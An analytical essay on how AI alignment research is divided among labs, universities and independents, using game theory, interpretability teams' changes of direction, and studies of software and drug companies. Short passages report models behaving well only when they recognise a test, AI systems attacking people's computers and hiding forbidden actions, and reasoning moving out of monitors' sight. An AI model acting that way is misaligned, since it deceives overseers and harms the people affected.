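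But the freedom lasts only as long as the grant. Someone who lives on one-year grants has to produce something every year that will impress a grantmaker, much as a postdoc has to produce papers. If an independent researcher gets $100,000 a year and spends three months of each year looking for the next grant, a full year of research costs about $133,000, without allowing for time spent on approaches that fail.

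Independent researchers may also spend longer on ideas that don't work. Someone working alone may take six months to discover that an idea has already failed, when a colleague could have pointed it out in ten minutes. Independent researchers also usually can't study a frontier model's internals or divide a large project among several people. They are well placed to take the first steps of an unusual agenda, but once it requires experiments or several kinds of expertise, they have to join or found an organization.

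### When AI does the theory

Universities and independent researchers have seemed well suited to theory because a theorist needs little besides time, but that may no longer be true. In September 2025 Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that AI could get a researcher unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole, correct research paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). Less than a year later, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson noted that an internal OpenAI model had solved another ten significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One was about how hard it is to find, even approximately, the point of a regular grid closest to a given point.

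A researcher outside OpenAI could not have used that model. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* pointed out in 2024 that labs were especially well placed to use AI in their safety research, because they often have more advanced models than the public does. OpenAI said in February 2026 that labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of inquiry, but its own model may have begun to undermine that claim by the summer.

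In the earlier example of comparative advantage, a lab researcher could produce 6 units of core research or 2 of speculative research in a year, and an academic could produce 1 unit of either. If an unreleased model raises the lab researcher's speculative output to *s* units and changes nothing else, the lab researcher gives up 6/*s* core units for each speculative unit, while the academic still gives up 1. The lab researcher therefore has the comparative advantage in speculative research when *s* is greater than 6.

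At *s* = 8, one of the ten lab researchers can produce 8 speculative units, while the other nine and the ten academics together produce 64 core units. If eight academics produce the 8 speculative units instead, the field gets 62 core units. The difference is small, but it reverses the earlier conclusion.

Two other possibilities restore the academics' advantage.

| Effect of the new model | Lab researcher: core or speculative | Academic: core or speculative | Core units given up per speculative unit, lab and academic | Who should do speculative work |
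|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 2 | 1 or 1 | 3 and 1 | Academics |
| Only the lab has it, and it speeds up speculative work fourfold | 6 or 8 | 1 or 1 | 0.75 and 1 | Lab |
| Only the lab has it, and it speeds up all work fourfold | 24 or 8 | 1 or 1 | 3 and 1 | Academics |
| Both have it, and it speeds up speculative work fourfold | 6 or 8 | 1 or 4 | 0.75 and 0.25 | Academics |

A model that speeds up all of a lab's work equally doesn't change the lab's comparative advantage, because the lab then gives up more core research for each hour it spends on theory. Core research involves a lot of programming and many experiments, and AI may speed those up as much as it speeds up proofs. If academics can use the same model, they keep their advantage even when it helps only with theory. The advantage shifts to the lab only if its model helps more with theory than with core research and outsiders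 lack access to it.

An outside company has shown how much access to an AI lab's non-public model can help. In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a 2008 conjecture about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. It comes down to the claim that if the value of a certain kind of simple polynomial varies enough, at least one of its inputs must substantially influence it. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026), PSI's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice. The proof builds on earlier work by academics, and PSI had it checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs step by step.

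The PSI researcher who ran the project had recently finished studying at MIT, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*. PSI had early access to the model, Claude Fable 5.2, and kept the result to itself until the model was close to release, which gave PSI time to show the proof to specialists. PSI also builds its own research tools, including memory systems, so the model alone may not explain its success. Still, a small company without Anthropic's researchers or computers used Anthropic's model to settle a famous problem. For this kind of theoretical work, access to the best model may matter more than working at the lab that made it.

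The example is less encouraging for outsiders without such an arrangement. Anthropic controlled pre-release access to the model, so an academic group with an equally good problem would have had to wait.

It is also unclear how far results like this carry over to alignment. Aaronson and Ambainis had stated their conjecture exactly, so PSI's system had a precise statement to prove and Lean could check the proof. Parts of ARC's agenda are similar, since a method for estimating a network's average output either beats sampling or doesn't. But in much of speculative alignment research, people are still looking for the right statement to prove, and Lean can't check whether a definition of agency captures what matters about a dangerous AI system. If proofs become easy to produce, the scarce people will be those who can find definitions worth proving things about, and they may work at any kind of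 organization.

### Leaving groundwork for AI researchers

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025) argues that slow theoretical work is still worth doing if AI automates research before the theory is finished. Even a very incomplete agenda can serve as instructions for later AI researchers. Without it, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to work on. The argument applies best to subjects like agent foundations and decision theory, which might otherwise take people decades, and less to interpretability or control, which may be useful sooner anyway.

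In a reply under the post, Charbel-Raphaël objected that short timelines probably do make such work about ten times less useful. Theory takes time away from work on existing systems or on policy, and a mistaken agenda could lead the AI researchers astray. A tenfold reduction doesn't require extreme pessimism. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI researchers will be capable and trustworthy enough in time, a 40% chance that someone will give them computing power for this agenda, and a 50% chance that the human groundwork will affect what they find. Multiplying these invented figures gives 10%.

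The chance that someone will provide the computing power depends more than the others on who runs the labs. Nikola Jurkovic argued in another reply that AI researchers will probably not pursue an agenda that a lab's leaders don't respect. People with long-term agendas should therefore work on their credibility, and leave projects that need a lot of engineering until AI has made engineering cheap. This advice favors small theoretical groups now, but disadvantages independent researchers with odd ideas and no reputation.

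John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought that lab leaders would matter much less. He argued that no lab had a lasting lead, and that as long as one kept selling access to a nearly state-of-the-art model, outsiders could use it for their own agendas. They needed skill at working with AI researchers. Lucas Teixeira answered that labs do have an advantage in computing power, and may use most of that power on their own projects once research is automated. Outside alignment work could then fall behind even if it moves faster than it does today.

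Thane Ruthenis added that labs might stop selling their best models to the public if the models became too useful to criminals, or might sell them only to large, wealthy customers. If progress also accelerates, a 90-day delay could leave outsiders with far weaker tools. Ruthenis suggested that a company on good terms with a lab could get early access and share it with a range of trusted alignment researchers.

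PSI, an outsider, produced its proof by using a frontier model on its own problem, as Wentworth expected outsiders to do, but it had the kind of early access that Ruthenis thought alignment researchers would need. A lab that wants outsiders to do speculative work could promise them computing time on its unreleased models for several years and let someone outside the lab choose the research agendas.

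## What happens when a laboratory drops a long-term agenda

When organizations specialize, the field stays balanced only if someone takes up the research that others drop. MIRI's change of direction left a gap that nobody had a duty to fill. A frontier lab can leave a larger gap when it drops an agenda, because it had more people and computing power to devote to the work.

### The volunteer's dilemma

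In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann analyzed a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone in a group benefits if at least one member does a job, but each would rather leave it to someone else. Suppose each of *n* organizations can pursue a long shot at a cost of *c*, and all of them gain *v*, which is greater than *c*, if at least one does. A second attempt adds nothing. An organization that knew nobody else would do the work would then do it itself.

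Now suppose the organizations are alike and decide without consulting one another. Each leaves the work to the others with probability *q*. An organization that pursues the long shot gets *v* − *c*. One that leaves it alone gets *v* unless the other *n* − 1 organizations leave it alone too, so it can expect *v*(1 − *q*^(*n* − 1)). In equilibrium both choices must be equally good. If pursuing the long shot were better, every organization would do so, and then each would want to stop. If leaving it alone were better, none would pursue it, and then each would want to start. Therefore

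*q*^(*n* − 1) = *c*/*v*

and the chance that nobody pursues the long shot is

*q*^*n* = (*c*/*v*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

If the cost is a fifth of the gain, the results are as follows.

| Organizations | Chance that any given one does the work | Chance that nobody does | Chance that two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 53% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 51% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% | 48% |

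Ten organizations are more likely than two to leave the work undone, because each has more reason to expect that another will do it. The ten also duplicate the work about half the time.

Long shots make the problem worse, because an attempt usually fails. Suppose each organization makes an attempt with probability *x*, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. An attempt then makes a difference only if it succeeds and no other does, so in equilibrium *pv*(1 − *px*)^(*n* − 1) = *c*, where *n* is the number of organizations, *v* is the gain to each from a success and *c* is the cost of an attempt. With ten organizations, a cost of a fifth of the gain and a 25% chance of success, *x* is about 10%. The chance that nobody tries is 36%, and on average only one organization tries. The ten would gain most as a group if nine of them tried.

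The model leaves out several things that make a gap less likely. Organizations talk to each other, and if one publicly commits to the work, the rest can safely leave it to that one. A funder can pay the cost. People who work on alignment also care about more than their own employer's gain. If each of the ten organizations in the table counted the gains of all ten as its own, *c*/*v* would be ten times smaller, and the chance that nobody acts would fall from 17% to about 1%.

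Another limitation of the model is that all its organizations think the long shot is worth pursuing and differ only over who should pay for it. In real life, a team that drops an agenda has often come to doubt it, and if the team explains its doubts well, it may persuade others to drop the agenda too.

### Google DeepMind changes course

Two frontier labs have publicly turned away from trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, which makes that agenda a good test case. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers first tried to match each neuron with one concept, such as cats, and failed. In 2023 they had more success with combinations of neurons. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a mixture of a few "features", each meant to stand for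 one concept. Tens of millions of dollars went into the field. By 2024 and 2025 much of the hope had gone. Different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. It would now work directly on problems that might decide whether AGI goes well, choosing those that suited its skills.

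The team had judged its autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations with few features. It improved that score, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable, so the team couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered. It learned much more once it tried to use the features. For instance, it had predicted that a classifier built from them would generalize better to unfamiliar data, which was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

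The team's favorite example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behavior on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become much better at recognizing tests and behaving well in them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran. The rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. Years of work on sparse autoencoders had produced no better way to fix the test than this one pair of prompts.

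Nanda and colleagues therefore recommended starting from a "proxy task", a problem on a present-day model that shows whether the research is making progress. They still supported curiosity-driven exploration, but aimed to check after two weeks whether it had produced anything they could test. They wanted work that would be useful within about ten years, and gave particular weight to the possibility that AGI would arrive in two to five years.

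They called ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and did not say it should stop. They couldn't rule out that it would succeed with more time, but they thought an additional researcher, in industry or academia, would probably achieve more with the pragmatic approach. They asked others to join them.

This request is hard to reconcile with field-level balance, which depends on outsiders continuing the work that labs drop. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that working at Google gave them access to frontier models and a lot of computing power, but they mostly left those advantages out of their case. They argued mainly from the comparative advantage of interpretability researchers over other safety researchers, such as skill in working with a model's internals and testing explanations of its behavior. A professor with the same skills would have the same advantage. If every interpretability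 researcher accepted the argument, the outsiders expected to continue the abandoned work would drop it too.

Nanda and colleagues expected that to be a distant problem. They agreed that some fraction of the field should do curiosity-driven science, but disagreed about how much it mattered. They thought there was already too much of it because researchers enjoy it, though they found it "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular was overcrowded. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work in this area. A field of that size could lose one team without much harm. Whether it could lose several depends on how many were still pursuing the original goal, and nobody seems to have counted them.

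### Anthropic follows a year later

In 2023, Anthropic called mechanistic interpretability a big, risky bet. Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the company's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term agenda of fully understanding how neural networks work. Over the previous year, the team had shifted toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It would also continue some basic science on how models think and how they generalize from training.

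Lindsey's reasons had less to do with failure than Google DeepMind's did, although he also wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. He gave more space to new demands on the team, including monitoring. Developers have relied on the chain of thought to monitor models, but models are doing more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, developers will need monitors that read a model's activations.

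The other demand comes from investigating incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted and what in its situation influenced the decision, and interpretability researchers are the natural people to ask. Lindsey's team has put a lot of work into such investigations.

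The long-term agenda now has a higher cost in the volunteer's dilemma, because a researcher who spends a year on complete reverse-engineering is unavailable for urgent work that hardly existed in 2023. If the cost doubled for all ten organizations in the earlier example, the chance that none of them would pursue the long shot would more than double.

But it is mainly the labs that now give up more by continuing long-term research. An outsider can't investigate an incident inside Anthropic without Anthropic's records, or build a monitor for a model that the company hasn't released. Only a lab can also put a monitor into use the following month. Lindsey's reasons therefore support the division of labor that OpenAI described in February, with labs doing the work that needs access to their models, but only if someone outside has the people and the desire to continue the rest.

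### Who kept going

Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, published the quickest reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, four days after the Google DeepMind post. He thought reports of the ambitious agenda's death were "greatly exaggerated". He wrote that researchers were finding simpler circuits that matched a network's computation more rigorously, and he saw many promising approaches to the central problem. One of his main reasons for wanting a mechanistic understanding was that it makes it much easier to find out what is going on when a model misbehaves.

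Gao's team trains networks with most of their connections missing so that there is less to untangle, whereas sparse autoencoders are used to untangle a network that has already been trained. OpenAI called this "a very ambitious bet" in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* and said it was a long way from explaining the company's most powerful models. For simple behaviors, though, the researchers found small circuits that they understood and that were enough to produce the behavior.

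A reader objected that nobody could fully understand a large model, because a person can't hold that much detail in mind. Even answering a single question would require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that changed the answer. The same reader still wanted most of the ambitious agendas to continue, partly because they seemed more likely to apply to AI systems very different from today's. That argument is about what the field needs and doesn't give anyone in particular a reason to do the work.

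Goodfire, an interpretability startup valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, also kept going. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published that October, its researcher Nick Cammarata argued that the field had misread the evidence that led it to sparse autoencoders. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers, including Cammarata, had taken this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. He now thinks the neuron detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, which both have.

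Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that another 7% or so have two related functions. In 2023, his project at OpenAI judged only 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures come from different models and different standards. For a closer comparison, the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to the older model and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons.

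If Cammarata is right, Google DeepMind's team may have been disappointed by a method it didn't need, and the original goal may be closer than it looked in 2025. Nanda doubts this. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and thought it too generous about what counts as a single meaning. He also worries that a researcher who can read each neuron separately could miss what neurons do together. For example, a neuron that recognizes pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron.

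The dispute is unresolved, but the field can have it because someone kept working on the agenda. A pragmatic team that drops exploratory work if it has no testable result after two weeks would probably not have spent many months looking at neurons one by one. Cammarata could do so outside the frontier labs because open models have become large enough to be worth studying. Goodfire has applied its methods to Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. But testingthewaters (2026), a sympathetic reader of Goodfire's work, noted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the labs knows whether the work carries over to models whose designs are secret. Goodfire also has investors, and like Conjecture, it may find that customers want something more immediate.

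Academics, the third group, have the least reason to follow a lab's priorities. Shallow Review lists several among the people working on reverse-engineering, including David Bau of Northeastern University. Bau also directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project that lets researchers elsewhere experiment on the internals of large open models. Sharing such a facility makes long-shot research cheaper for every university. In Mounk's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, Bau reduced much of the subject to what information a network holds and what it uses that information for. He said a neuroscientist may need five years to study a handful of a mouse's neurons, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals in minutes but then has to make sense of them.

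### Can anyone plan for a breakthrough?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, objected to how Google DeepMind's team reached its decision. He thought that reasoning from comparative advantage, benefits within ten years, and theories of change (explanations of how work would lead to a good outcome) itself steers people away from important science, which is often driven by curiosity and a wish to find deep truths. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

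Ngo later distinguished three kinds of work. Some people mainly produce evidence to persuade politicians and company leaders. Others use engineering to make models somewhat better aligned. He wanted more of the third kind, science that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and let people know in advance whether it had worked. He feared that pragmatic interpretability would aim at engineering but drift toward persuasion.

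Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, was among those who disagreed. He mainly argued that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work, so people who think they can succeed that way should generally prefer it. Methods such as chain-of-thought monitoring and AI control might be enough to prevent a catastrophe even if nobody develops a theory of intelligence. Shah also thought Ngo should have said openly that the disagreement depended on this point.

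Newton and Darwin are weak evidence, because we remember the curious people who were right and forget the far larger number whose curiosity led nowhere. Nanda's team had spent months on a promising idea with little to show for it. But the reply about incremental progress doesn't answer Ngo's objection. Even if most progress is incremental, a few breakthroughs can account for much of the value, and a field that needs one can't get it by adding up small improvements.

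Ngo's objection also reveals a weakness in the earlier comparative advantage examples, which assumed that each researcher's yearly output of speculative research was known. If nobody can estimate that output, organizations comparing their options will all tend to choose the one whose benefits they can see, and the field as a whole may do too little exploring even if each decision looks sensible.

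One remedy is for some organizations to skip the comparison and hire people for their judgment about which questions are deep, without asking them for a theory of change. This would be hard to defend in a lab with an urgent incident to investigate, and easier at a university or a nonprofit with long, unrestricted grants. Read this way, Ngo's objection supports specialization, but not the kind in which every organization calculates its own comparative advantage.

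### OpenAI's Superalignment team

A supporter of organization-level balance might answer that labs should reserve a fixed share of their resources for speculative work, so that researchers don't have to argue for it every year. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team, led by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. In one line of research, it studied whether a weak model could supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system.

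The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never given it the promised share of computing power and had repeatedly turned down its requests.

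The wording of the promise was a weakness. A fifth of the computing power a company has on a certain date is a fixed amount, so if the company's total doubles every year, that amount is only 2.5% of the total three years later. Nobody outside the company enforced the promise or could see how much computing power the team received, so the public learned of the shortage from people who were leaving or who spoke anonymously.

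This is only one case, and an unusual one. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. A team whose leader had just been on the losing side of that fight was in a weak position to ask for scarce equipment. A lab with calmer management might have kept its word. But a protected share is meant to survive periods when a company's leaders have other priorities, and this one failed during such a period.

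Some of the research continued after the team ended. Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work, and in 2025 OpenAI still had interpretability researchers pursuing ambitious projects that might not succeed. By then OpenAI had no public promise to reserve any share of its resources for such work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made no such promise either, and it was moving away from such projects.

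### Handing over an agenda

These cases don't support either position well. Giving every lab some speculative work is supposed to prevent gaps, but a lab can keep a mix and still drop any agenda within it. If Google DeepMind had reserved a tenth of its alignment research for speculative work, its interpretability team could have filled that tenth with something else. There is also little sign that managers forced the change. Nanda and colleagues said that they had a lot of autonomy and were not trying to prove themselves useful to Google. The mix did let researchers take their skills to new problems without having to look for new jobs, as its supporters promise.

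Field-level balance did better on the main point, because the agenda continued after Google DeepMind dropped it, but nobody had arranged this. Gao and Goodfire stayed because they disagreed with the reasons for leaving, and the academics already had their own plans. The departures were also connected. Nanda's team thanked Lindsey for comments on its post and took its main example from Lindsey's group. In the volunteer's dilemma, an organization has more reason to take on the work when it sees another leave, but here each lab gave arguments for leaving that might persuade the next one to do the same.

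A lab can make its departure less harmful. Google DeepMind's team announced the change and described what had failed. Later the same month, it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of interpretability tools for Google's open models. Anyone who wanted to continue the work could start from what the team had published. A lab could go further and give notice before it moves its staff, so that a funder has time to look for a successor.

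At the invented figure of $300,000 a year per researcher, replacing a team of 20 would cost $6 million a year, less than 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. Finding the 20 people would be much harder than paying them, because most of those who know the work best are still employed by the lab that stopped doing it.

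## What studies of companies and drug development show

Alignment organizations are too few and too young for a good statistical comparison. Companies have faced a similar choice for much longer, because they have to decide how to divide their spending between improving current products and looking for new ones. Researchers have compared hundreds of software companies and thousands of drug developers to see which arrangements work.

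### Exploration and exploitation

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguished two activities that compete for an organization's resources: exploration, which includes search, experimentation, risk-taking and discovery, and exploitation, which includes refinement, efficiency and putting existing knowledge to use. An organization that only explores spends resources on many experiments but develops few of them, while one that only exploits can get stuck with a method that works fairly well and never find a better one.

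Speculative research is exploration, and much core research is closer to exploitation, but the categories match only roughly. A lab that invents a new way to monitor its models is exploring in March's sense, even if it expects results within months. Studies of companies mostly compare familiar work with new work, which isn't quite the same as comparing likely successes with unlikely ones.

March argued that exploitation tends to crowd out exploration because the rewards of exploitation are more certain, arrive sooner and are easier to trace to the people who earned them. A team that gets better at something is rewarded for doing more of it, and improves further by doing so.

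March also simulated an organization of 50 people who held beliefs about 30 yes-or-no facts. The people gradually adopted the organization's official beliefs, and the organization learned from members who were right more often than it was. Eventually everyone agreed, whether or not they were right. Organizations whose members conformed slowly ended up with more correct beliefs, because an organization can learn only from people who disagree with it.

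This is a cost of putting speculative and core researchers in the same lab. A small theory team that eats lunch with a large post-training team hears about useful results, but it may also absorb its colleagues' assumptions until people across the lab hold similar beliefs despite working on different projects. But the simulation can't show how fast real researchers conform, and people at separate organizations may conform to one another too.

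According to March, individuals, organizations and whole social systems all face the problem of balance. Gupta, Smith and Shalley (2006), in *The interplay between exploration and exploitation*, therefore asked whether every organization has to strike a balance itself. Un (2007), in *Managing the Innovators for Exploration and Exploitation*, credits them and others with the argument that companies can specialize because they deal with other companies, and can leave the balance to the system as a whole. This argument applies field-level balance to business, where one company might design new products, for example, while another concentrates on making them.

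The argument works only if the specialists can rely on each other. Un objects that the manufacturer may refuse to make the product as the designer intended, or the designer may not do its part. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A nonprofit that spends five years on a safety method for frontier models is in a position similar to the designer's, because only a few labs could use the method and any of them can decline.

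Un describes two ways for one company to both explore and exploit. An "ambidextrous" company gives the two activities to separate units, much as a lab might set up a speculative team with its own leader. Other companies alternate, exploring for some years and then exploiting what they found, as Conjecture did when it ended its exploratory phase. Un prefers a third way, in which the same employees do both, with team rewards and job rotation, because new products need to combine new and existing knowledge. Un did not test this theory.

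### Software companies

Stettner and Lavie (2014), in *Ambidexterity Under Scrutiny*, tested where companies should place exploration and exploitation. They studied 190 American software companies from 1990 to 2001 and measured exploration in three modes: internal work, alliances and acquisitions. Within a company, they counted a new product as exploration and a new version of an old product as exploitation. For alliances, joint research was exploration and joint marketing was exploitation. For acquisitions, buying a company in a distant line of business was exploration and buying a similar one was exploitation.

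Stettner and Lavie scored each company from 0 (all exploitation) to 1 (all exploration) in each mode, and estimated how the scores related to its stock market value the following year. They expected a company with a score near the middle to do badly because its working habits would conflict, its managers would apply lessons from one activity to the other, and it would not master either. They did not measure any of these mechanisms directly.

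Companies did worse when they balanced the two activities internally. The coefficients Stettner and Lavie publish imply that a company that only refined existing products was worth about 17% more than a balanced one, a gap of about 0.16 in log market value. They report a gap of 0.65, which would make it almost twice as valuable, but this appears to be a miscalculation. For acquisitions, their coefficients imply a gap of 0.45, or about 56%, but they report 1.61, a fivefold difference. Balance within alliances made no significant difference.

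Comparing modes is more useful, and the reported differences between them do match the coefficients. The table gives the market values that the estimates imply for different combinations of internal work and acquisitions.

| Work inside the company | Acquisitions | Market value compared with exploitation in both |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Exploitation | Same |
| Exploitation | Exploration | 86% higher |
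| Exploration | Exploitation | 43% higher |
| Exploration | Exploration | 37% lower |
| Half of each | Half of each | 14% higher |

The best combination was to refine existing products internally and buy companies that did something different. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, worked this way. It bought start-ups for their new technology and let the start-ups' product teams stay in their own offices, while Cisco's existing organization concentrated on marketing and support.

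These results favor a lab that does core research itself and gets speculative research from outside. They don't favor doing core research alone, since companies that only exploited did worse than those that also acquired something new. But the estimates in the table come from only 77 companies, and the difference between the second and third rows is too uncertain to show that exploring through acquisitions is better than exploring internally.

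A lab's dealings with outside researchers usually look more like an alliance than an acquisition. For alliances, Stettner and Lavie found no significant advantage in combining internal exploitation with external exploration over doing only one of the two. They found that this combination did about 31% better than the reverse, with exploration inside and exploitation through alliances. That result fits the division of labor OpenAI proposed in February, but the support is modest because it shows only which activity to keep inside if an organization combines the two.

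Stock prices also reflect what investors expect, and the study covers the years of the dot-com boom. Stettner and Lavie adjusted for the market's yearly rises and falls, but investors may have been especially keen on companies that made bold purchases.

Most earlier studies had found that companies benefit from balance. For example, He and Wong (2004), which Un cites, found that manufacturers in Singapore grew their sales faster if they pursued both kinds of innovation, and more slowly if they leaned heavily toward one. Stettner and Lavie thought such results conflicted partly because researchers had looked at only one mode at a time. A company whose own product launches look unbalanced may get its new ideas from a partner.

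### Drug companies with one candidate

Drug development is a better test of whether organizations stop when they should, because every candidate has to pass through the same stages. In the United States, Phase I trials mainly test whether a drug is safe. Phase II trials also test whether it works, and Phase III trials test it on many more patients. A company must decide after each phase whether to pay for the next.

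Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drug candidates that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Mature companies, most of which had many other drugs, had 139 of them. Early-stage companies, which usually had one or two drugs in development and none on the market, had the other 96.

Guedj and Scharfstein expected early-stage companies to continue too often. Suppose a Phase II trial costs *I* and succeeds with probability *p*, success is worth *X*, and the company could sell the abandoned drug for *A*. The company should run the trial only if

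*pX* − *I* ≥ *A*

But the managers also gain something from continuing, *b*, because they keep their jobs and go on using skills that may be worth little elsewhere. They will therefore run the trial if

*pX* − *I* + *b* ≥ *A*

If the trial costs $20 million, success is worth $100 million and the abandoned drug is worth nothing, the company should stop when the chance of success is below 20%. If continuing is worth $10 million to the managers, they will stop only when the chance is below 10%. A drug with a 12% chance then goes into a trial that loses shareholders $8 million on average. This can happen without dishonesty, since *b* can also represent the managers' excessive optimism about their own drug.

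The managers of a large company also like to keep busy, but they can work on any of several drugs, so they have less reason to protect a particular one. If they can't afford to test them all, they should choose the most promising.

The results fit this prediction. Within two years, early-stage companies moved 61% of their candidates into Phase II, compared with 45% for mature companies. Of the candidates that reached Phase II, 14% of the early-stage companies' went on to Phase III within three years, compared with 35% of the mature companies'. Tumors shrank in 6% of patients in the early-stage companies' Phase II trials and 12% in the mature companies'. In the trials that began promptly, however, this difference wasn't statistically significant before Guedj and Scharfstein added controls.

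They then split the early-stage companies by whether they had at least $30 million in cash.

| Company | Candidates in Phase I | Went on to Phase II | Then went on to Phase III | Share of all candidates reaching Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mature | 139 | 63 (45%) | 22 (35%) | 16% |
| Early-stage, little cash | 55 | 28 (51%) | 7 (25%) | 13% |
| Early-stage, plenty of cash | 41 | 31 (76%) | 1 (3%) | 2% |

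Companies with little cash had to persuade outsiders to pay for the next trial, and they behaved much like mature companies. Companies with plenty of cash could continue without outside funding, and they took three-quarters of their candidates into Phase II. Only one of those 31 candidates went further.

The last column suggests that reluctance to stop isn't the whole explanation. If the cash-rich companies had started with equally good drugs and continued with more of them, at least as many of their candidates should have reached Phase III as at mature companies. Far fewer did, so their drugs were probably worse from the start, or they ran their trials less well. Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira had earlier found a similar pattern and attributed it to large companies' greater experience with trials. Guedj and Scharfstein also suggest that companies may raise most of their cash when investors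 value the industry highly. If investors are less selective at such times, some of the money will go to companies with weak ideas.

Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that early-stage companies' drugs would have been worth more if they had worked, which could have justified taking bigger risks. These drugs were about as novel as the mature companies' drugs, and the seven that reached the market averaged $108 million in sales in their third year, compared with $204 million for the mature companies' drugs.

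A nonprofit with one agenda has a similar reason to continue. Its staff have specialized skills and are publicly known for believing in the agenda, and its donors gave money to support it. MIRI is a prominent example of a specialist that stopped, but one exception doesn't show how often others continue for too long. The comparison with companies is the best evidence for the claim that mixed organizations find it easier to end failing projects.

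Howard Hughes Medical Institute scientists did well with years of secure money, but cash-rich drug companies apparently wasted much of theirs, which complicates the case for long-term funding. One difference is that the scientists could change direction, while a company with one drug has no other project to switch to. A funder that gives a single-agenda nonprofit a long grant could therefore let the staff keep the grant if they abandon the agenda. That would reduce *b*, because they would no longer need the agenda to keep their jobs.

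Oversight by a partner may not make an organization better at stopping projects. About 62% of the early-stage companies' drugs were part of an alliance, usually with a large pharmaceutical company that helped pay for the trials. Those drugs were about as likely to go into Phase II as the ones the companies developed alone. The same may be true when a lab sponsors a nonprofit's research.

Having other projects helps only if the staff can do them. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (Gautheron, 2023) studied how 2,094 high-energy physicists changed subjects between 2000 and 2019 and found that the effort of learning a new area strongly shaped their moves. A lab could probably move an interpretability researcher to monitoring within weeks, but an expert in agent foundations might need a year of retraining, and so has a reason to defend a failing agenda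 even at a large organization.

### Who tries the neglected ideas

A field needs people to start unusual projects as well as stop bad ones. Arora, Hasan and Miles (2025) argue in *If You Had One Shot* that a few companies with many projects each will try a wider range of ideas than many companies with one project each.

Their model separates an approach from an attempt to make it work. Trying to treat Alzheimer's disease by removing a particular protein from the brain is an approach, and testing one drug that might do so is an attempt. If the approach is a dead end, every attempt at it is likely to fail.

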